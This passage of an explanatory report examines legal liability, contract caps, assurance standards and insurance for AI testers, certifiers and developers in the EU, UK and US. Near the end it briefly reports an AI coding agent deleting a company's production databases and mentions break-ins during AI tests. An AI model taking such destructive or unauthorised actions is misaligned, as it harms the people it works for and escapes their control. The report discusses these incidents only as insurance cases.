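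| Benchmark publisher | Almost certainly not | Questions and scores are information, which the directive does not treat as a product |
| Firm that tests the assistant for a client | No | It provides a service that is not part of the product |
| Maker of a testing tool sold as software | Possibly | The tool is a product, but the victim must connect its defect to her injury |
| Maker of a safety filter inside the app | If the filter is defective | The filter is a component |

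The hospital group in the original example ran its own app. If it had also built the app, it would be a manufacturer under the directive and could not treat the fault as a supplier's responsibility.

The liability of a testing tool's maker is the hardest to determine. Suppose the software company bought a tool that searches for unsafe medical advice, and a bug made the tool skip every conversation with a long record. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The patient could argue that the bug led the company to sell a dangerous assistant. The tool's maker would reply that the assistant injured her, and that the tool was not part of the assistant. The directive does not clearly rule out her claim, but she would be asking a court to extend product liability to a tool she never encountered.

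If a testing firm had used the same faulty tool on the company's behalf, it would have sold a service and fallen outside the directive. Two firms could miss the same hazard through the same bug and face different liability only because one sold the software and the other ran it. A live monitoring service, however, would count as a component if the assistant could not perform one of its functions without it.

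### National law and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national laws that governments report.

A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a state is late in implementing it, the patient would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret as consistently with the directive as they can. She might also be able to claim against the state for its delay.

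The directive leaves claims based on carelessness to national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so that October. Critics had questioned whether the EU needed another liability law alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and the Commission was trying to simplify regulation. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Opponents had a reasonable argument, since the product liability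 rules do not cover discrimination, purely financial loss or careless use by a deployer.

The proposed disclosure power did not cover auditors and evaluators, so people harmed by their mistakes lost less protection than this history might suggest. Claims against them still depend on national law. In France, a person whose fault harms someone else must generally compensate the victim, including for financial loss. German law compensates for harm to health and property more readily than for financial loss, unless the defendant broke a statute meant to protect the claimant. German judges have treated medical device law as protecting patients from careless notified bodies, and might treat the AI Act the same way. That would not help a claim against a voluntary auditor, because the Act imposes no comparable duties on voluntary auditors.

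### The kidney patient's claim

Suppose the software company first sells the assistant in September 2028, after a notified body has certified it. As in the original example, the app drops the kidney patient's diagnosis and she takes ibuprofen on the assistant's advice. Her kidneys fail, and her losses come to €300,000.

The patient's best claim is against the software company, because she does not have to prove that it was careless. She shows the court her medical record and the conversation to make her claim plausible, and asks for the text that the app sent to the model. The missing diagnosis is strong evidence of a defect, since patients can expect an assistant that uses their records not to omit a serious illness without warning them. If the company withholds the text, the court will presume the defect.

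Kidney damage is typical of what ibuprofen can do to someone with her condition, so the court should presume causation too. The company could try to show that her kidneys would have failed anyway. It could also argue that she knew about her disease and ignored the warning on the packet, which might reduce her damages.

She would probably lose against the model's developer, because the model gave ordinary advice based on the text it received and the fault came from the design of the app. She could sue the hospital under national law if, for example, it had ignored an instruction about long records. Even if the hospital was partly to blame, the software company would owe her the full €300,000. Its terms of use could not change this, because the directive forbids contracts that limit liability to the injured person.

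The certificate gives the company very little protection because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, the CE mark does not protect a manufacturer from product liability. The certificate may help the company argue that it met the mandatory safety requirements, but a product can meet them all and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that resulted from obeying the law, but no law required the app to drop old diagnoses.

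The company might also use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Some member states may choose not to allow this defence. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so it is not enough that the company and its assessor both missed the fault, which a long-established test would have revealed.

After paying the patient, the company may want to recover the money from the notified body. The directive lets one liable business seek a contribution from another, but it does not list notified bodies among those liable. The company would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law, subject to any liability cap. It would also have to explain why the notified body should have found a limit the company had built into its own app. The claim would almost certainly fail if the company had hidden the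 limit from the notified body.

If the software company goes bankrupt first, the patient may have to sue the notified body herself. She would need to prove that the body was careless and that a proper assessment would have kept the app off the market or led the company to fix it. The directive allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money.

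## Contracts, assurance standards and insurance

A company that has compensated an injured patient may try to recover the money from the firm that tested its product. How much it recovers depends mainly on their contract, and testing firms that publish their terms usually cap their liability at roughly the fees they charge. Assurance standards set out what each party to a check must do but don't provide compensation. Insurance does, although since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies.

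### Published terms of testers and model suppliers

Mindgard attacks its clients' AI systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Under its *Master Services Agreement* (2026), the client takes the service "as is", and Mindgard "does not guarantee that all vulnerabilities will be identified". Mindgard does promise reasonable efforts, but if it breaks that promise, the client's only remedy is to have the work done again.

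The client may not show anyone the results, or even a summary, without Mindgard's consent, unless the law requires it or someone needs them to fix the problem. This ban may protect Mindgard better than the disclaimer does. If an outsider sued under section 552 of the *Restatement*, Mindgard could plausibly argue that it never expected outsiders to rely on reports that its clients must keep private.

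A certifier can't use the same protection, because clients buy certificates to show to other people. UL Solutions, which grew out of the Underwriters Laboratories of the *Hempstead* case, sells an AI safety certificate for software. The certificate's *Service Terms* (2026) let a client advertise the result with UL's permission, but the client may not imply that UL endorses the product or guarantees anything about it. The client must also continue its own testing of the product and tell UL if it learns of a substantial hazard to users.

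The table adds Gray Swan, an AI security company, and two model suppliers. It draws on Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and an OpenAI services agreement dated May 2025.

| Supplier | Most it normally owes the customer | What the customer must do | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | 12 months' fees | Get permission for the tests and decide whether to rely on the results | Those arising from its use of the service, including tests it had no right to authorise |
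| Gray Swan | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Judge whether outputs are accurate and suitable | Those based on its negligence or unauthorised use |
| UL Solutions | The fees and expenses paid | Test the product and report hazards | None in the service terms |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Judge outputs and warn users to check facts | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited use |
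| OpenAI | 12 months' payments | Judge outputs | Those related to its own applications or content |

Large customers can negotiate better terms, and the contracts between frontier developers and testing firms such as Irregular are private. Broad disclaimers have been common for several years, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) compared five AI developers' terms and found that all five disclaimed warranties and liability for most types of damages.

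The last column can matter more than the caps. Suppose the hospital group built its app on OpenAI's model, and the kidney patient sues OpenAI. Her claim concerns the hospital's own application, so the hospital would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs. The cap in OpenAI's agreement does not apply to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the hospital could owe. But if OpenAI made an ordinary mistake, it would owe the hospital no more than 12 months' payments. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it covers claims related to a customer's inputs, and Anthropic could argue that a shortened medical record is an input.

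### What the clauses cannot do

A liability cap does not reliably protect a firm that lies. In *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), a Delaware court held that the seller of a company could not rely on a cap if it had deliberately lied in the contract. California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, and English courts do not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud in obtaining a contract. A testing firm that reported tests it had never run would therefore probably be unable to rely on its cap.

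Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake, and American states differ on whether a contract can excuse it. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper in Manhattan. New York's highest court held that neither an exclusion of liability nor a nominal cap on it could protect a company that showed reckless indifference to the rights of others. OpenAI's agreement contains a similar exception, but UL's service terms do not. Missing an unusual hazard would rarely count as gross negligence, but ignoring a warning that a test network was open to the internet might.

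Mindgard's contracts with clients outside the United States fall under English law, which has no separate rule for gross negligence but restricts liability caps more broadly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, the firm relying on the clause must prove that it is reasonable. In judging a cap, the court considers the firm's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

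In the 1990s, an error in software from the computer company ICL made St Albans council overestimate how many people would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, but the courts found the cap unreasonable and did not enforce it, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. An English court might be more willing to uphold a small testing firm's cap, especially if the client was a large developer with its own lawyers.

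A contract also cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The patient can sue a tester for more than the cap, provided she can show that it owed her a duty of care. IAPP describes a lawsuit over a data breach at the hotel chain Marriott, in which an American judge found that Marriott's technology contractor, Accenture, had an independent duty to the hotel's customers. Accenture's long and close involvement with the security systems was a significant factor. A tester with two weeks' access would have a much weaker connection to the patient. If she won, the tester might still recover the damages from its client through an indemnity.

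### A $100,000 test that saves the tester $4,000

Suppose a testing firm charges $200,000 to examine a product and caps its liability at the same amount. There is a 4% chance that it will miss a hazard that would cost $50 million. A further test would cost the firm $100,000 and reduce that chance to 2%.

The further test would reduce expected losses by 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million, which is ten times its cost. The firm would save at most 0.02 × $200,000, or $4,000, so unless someone pays it to run the test, it is at least $96,000 better off skipping it. Its actual saving would be smaller, because a client would have to discover the mistake, sue and prove carelessness before the firm paid anything.

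| Liability cap | Expected liability the test saves the firm | Firm's gain or loss from running it |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4,000 | −$96,000 |
| $1 million | $20,000 | −$80,000 |
| $5 million | $100,000 | 0 |
| $20 million | $400,000 | +$300,000 |
| None | $1 million | +$900,000 |

The firm gains by running the test only if the cap exceeds $5 million, 25 times the fee. If only half of justified claims succeed, the cap has to exceed $10 million. Raising the cap also has little effect on a firm with few assets. A firm worth $3 million cannot pay more than that, so without insurance it would act much as if its cap were $3 million.

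NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) suggests that healthy independent evaluation may depend on exposing auditors to liability and protecting researchers from it. In this example, $200,000 of exposure would hardly change an auditor's behaviour. Without any cap, however, the firm would expect to pay $1 million in damages even after running the further test, so it would have to raise its fee from $200,000 to about $1.3 million. With a cap just above $5 million, a fee of about $400,000 would be enough, and the client would cut its expected loss by $1 million for an extra $200,000.

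Reputation could have the same effect as a higher cap. With the original cap, the firm would run the test if a missed hazard would also cost it more than $4.8 million in future profits. A well-known auditor might have that much to lose, but a start-up probably wouldn't. If only one missed hazard in four became public and was traced to the tester, the threshold would rise to $19.2 million. Confidential reports make such discoveries less likely.

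The prospect of repeat business can make the firm more or less careful. A client that finds out about the missed hazard may never return, which gives the firm another reason to be careful. But a client in a hurry to release its product may also leave if the firm insists on another test. Suppose that client is worth $2 million in future profits and insisting raises the chance of losing it by five percentage points. The firm's expected loss is then $100,000, which effectively doubles the price of the test.

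The client could pay for the test itself. If it expected to bear the whole $50 million loss, it would spend $100,000 to save $1 million, and the testing firm's cap would do little harm. But the client might not pay if it didn't know that the test would be useful, or if most of the loss would fall on strangers who are unlikely to recover it. A client that expected to bear less than $5 million of the loss would, like the testing firm, choose not to pay for the test.

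### What each certificate attests

Standards can partly offset this weak incentive by specifying what a checker must do. Four of them divide the work as follows.

| Standard | Whose work it governs | What the result attests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An organisation that builds or uses AI | It has a working system for managing AI risks | Whether any particular AI product is safe |
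| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify organisations to 42001 | The certifier has suitable staff and procedures | Whether it did a particular audit well |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The certifier is competent and impartial | What a product must do to count as safe |
| ISAE 3000 | Accountants checking claims other than past financial figures | A stated claim holds up, to a stated level of assurance | Anything outside that claim |

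An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must have policies, named roles, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI work. UL Solutions also sells this certification, and its *Service Terms* (2026) for the service state that the certificate is not an "approval, endorsement, or guarantee" of any AI system. The client keeps "sole responsibility" for its systems and their outputs. The PIP case showed that a company with a certified management system can still sell an unsafe product.

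The client must also notify UL before deploying a material change that could affect its conformity, including a change to its models, data or main suppliers. If it doesn't, the certificate becomes invalid. Certification typically lasts three years, with checks at least once a year, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether an unreported change has already invalidated it.

ISO/IEC 17065 comes closest to assigning responsibility for a mistake. The certifier remains responsible for its decision to certify, even if it pays a laboratory to run the tests, and must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. But the standard sets neither a minimum amount of cover nor the safety criteria. For its AI safety certificate, UL alone identifies the criteria and may write new ones if none exist. That is reasonable in a new field, but a buyer who hasn't read the criteria learns very little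 from the certificate.

Under ISAE 3000, the company remains responsible for its claim and the accountant for her conclusion about it, even if she relies on an outside expert. For "reasonable" assurance, she needs enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all material respects. For "limited" assurance, she does less work and states only that she found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability.

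Suppose the claim is that the hospital's assistant passes each patient's whole record to the model. For limited assurance, the accountant might interview engineers and look at a few logs, and could easily miss the fault. For reasonable assurance, she would probably try some long records and find it. If the claim is only that the developer follows its written risk procedure, she could give reasonable assurance without opening the app. A buyer therefore needs to know both the claim and the level of assurance.

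Kim and colleagues note that in more mature industries, trained and independent professionals carry out assurance under established standards, and they hope AI will do the same. None of the four standards gives an injured person a legal claim, though a court could use them as evidence of what a careful checker would have done.

### The exclusions of January 2026

A business usually buys several kinds of liability insurance. A general liability policy covers injuries and property damage, while an errors and omissions policy covers careless professional work. Few of these policies used to mention AI, so they might cover it by default. Rosanes (2026) writes in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputed claims. The law firm Fenwick compares the situation with the early years of cyber risk, before insurers excluded it from general policies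 and sold separate cover.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a separate form of cover for finished products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". The hospital's assistant fits that definition. If the company that sells it had a general liability policy with the broadest exclusion, the insurer would not pay for the patient's kidney failure.

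The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so it would leave a firm whose business is testing AI with very little professional cover.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's AI exclusion forms. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. Insurers also have a reason not to use the exclusions, since nearly every business uses AI and a policy that excludes it is harder to sell. No leading court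 case had yet interpreted the exclusions.

Other policies may still cover some AI losses. According to Jones Day (2026), cyber and technology errors and omissions policies may cover some privacy claims, and cyber or property policies may cover business interruption. The insurer AXA XL named four AI loss scenarios in September, including a defective output that harms a third party. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), AXA XL wrote that each scenario would involve different policies, but did not publicly say which policies would pay for which scenario.

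### Policies that cover AI, and AIUC-1

AI exclusions create a market for replacement cover. Munich Re and Armilla offer generative AI cover, and Testudo, a start-up working through the Lloyd's market in London, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' AI. The policy covers, among other things, injuries and financial losses caused by AI outputs. Testudo promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits" and planned not to insure AI developers at first. It chose a claims-made policy, which generally covers only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Heartland's insurers waited about ten years before demanding money from Trustwave, and by then a policy of this kind might have lapsed.

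Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its certification standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, including ones for security and reliability. An accredited auditor reviews a company's evidence every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. A certified company can then buy insurance for its agents.

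InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the voice company ElevenLabs as the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would produce 600 failures. The test results are useful to an insurer setting a price, but they don't show that an agent is safe, and real customers may do things that the tests didn't cover.

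BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the result as "credible, independent evidence". That independence depends on AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this arrangement to bond issuers paying rating agencies. He adds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The company also chooses and pays the auditor.

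AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, which kept its fee when a bond defaulted. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the effect as a reduction in AIUC's commission. If that is AIUC's whole stake, a large claim would fall mostly on the insurer behind the policy, and AIUC would lose some future income. Its incentive would then be between an auditor's and an insurer's.

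### Are insurers' incentives better than auditors'?

In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the client for up to $10 million would save 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000, if somebody ran the further test, so it could profitably pay for the test. An insurer that covered only the testing firm, with its $200,000 cap, would save no more than the firm would. Insurance therefore improves the incentive to test only when the insurer covers someone who would bear a large part of the loss.

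Even then, the insurer must be able to tell a 4% risk from a 2% risk, and it has little history to learn from. Business policies usually last a year, so a client could take the benefit of a test its insurer paid for and switch to a cheaper competitor. An insurer can also respond to a risk by raising the premium or excluding the risk from coverage, neither of which makes the product safer. Insurers have no financial reason to prevent harm for which none of their clients would be liable, so they will not pay for tests to protect a rejected job applicant or a hacked bystander who has no practical legal claim.

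Insurers have a better reason than auditors to look for hazards, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet that AI insurers act on this incentive. AIUC's quarterly tests are promising, but Testudo expected its light checks to help sell its policy.

### The search for a paid claim

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it does not reach the top 20 in insurance claims data. Allianz Commercial is following AI claims worth millions of euros and thinks a single case could cost the industry about $100 million. One example is a suit over a truck crash, in which the victim claims a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.

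Allianz thinks the confirmed losses are only a small part of the total, because AI probably contributes to many cyberattacks and business failures in ways that nobody can prove (*AI Risk*). This is plausible, though an insurer has a commercial interest in customers worrying about AI. The recorded cases also seem to differ from the market that new insurers hope to serve. Businesses that merely use AI barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that Sellers (2026) describes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

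Some of those businesses have suffered losses. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the incident to examine the confusion over insurance cover. The break-ins during AI tests raised the same problem. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that weren't designed for autonomous systems.

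By early December 2026, no insurer appeared to have publicly reported paying a claim under a policy written specifically for AI, so a hospital choosing between two such policies could compare only their wording and price. The lack of reports doesn't mean that insurers refuse to pay, because the policies are new, liability claims often take years, and insurers seldom publish settlements.
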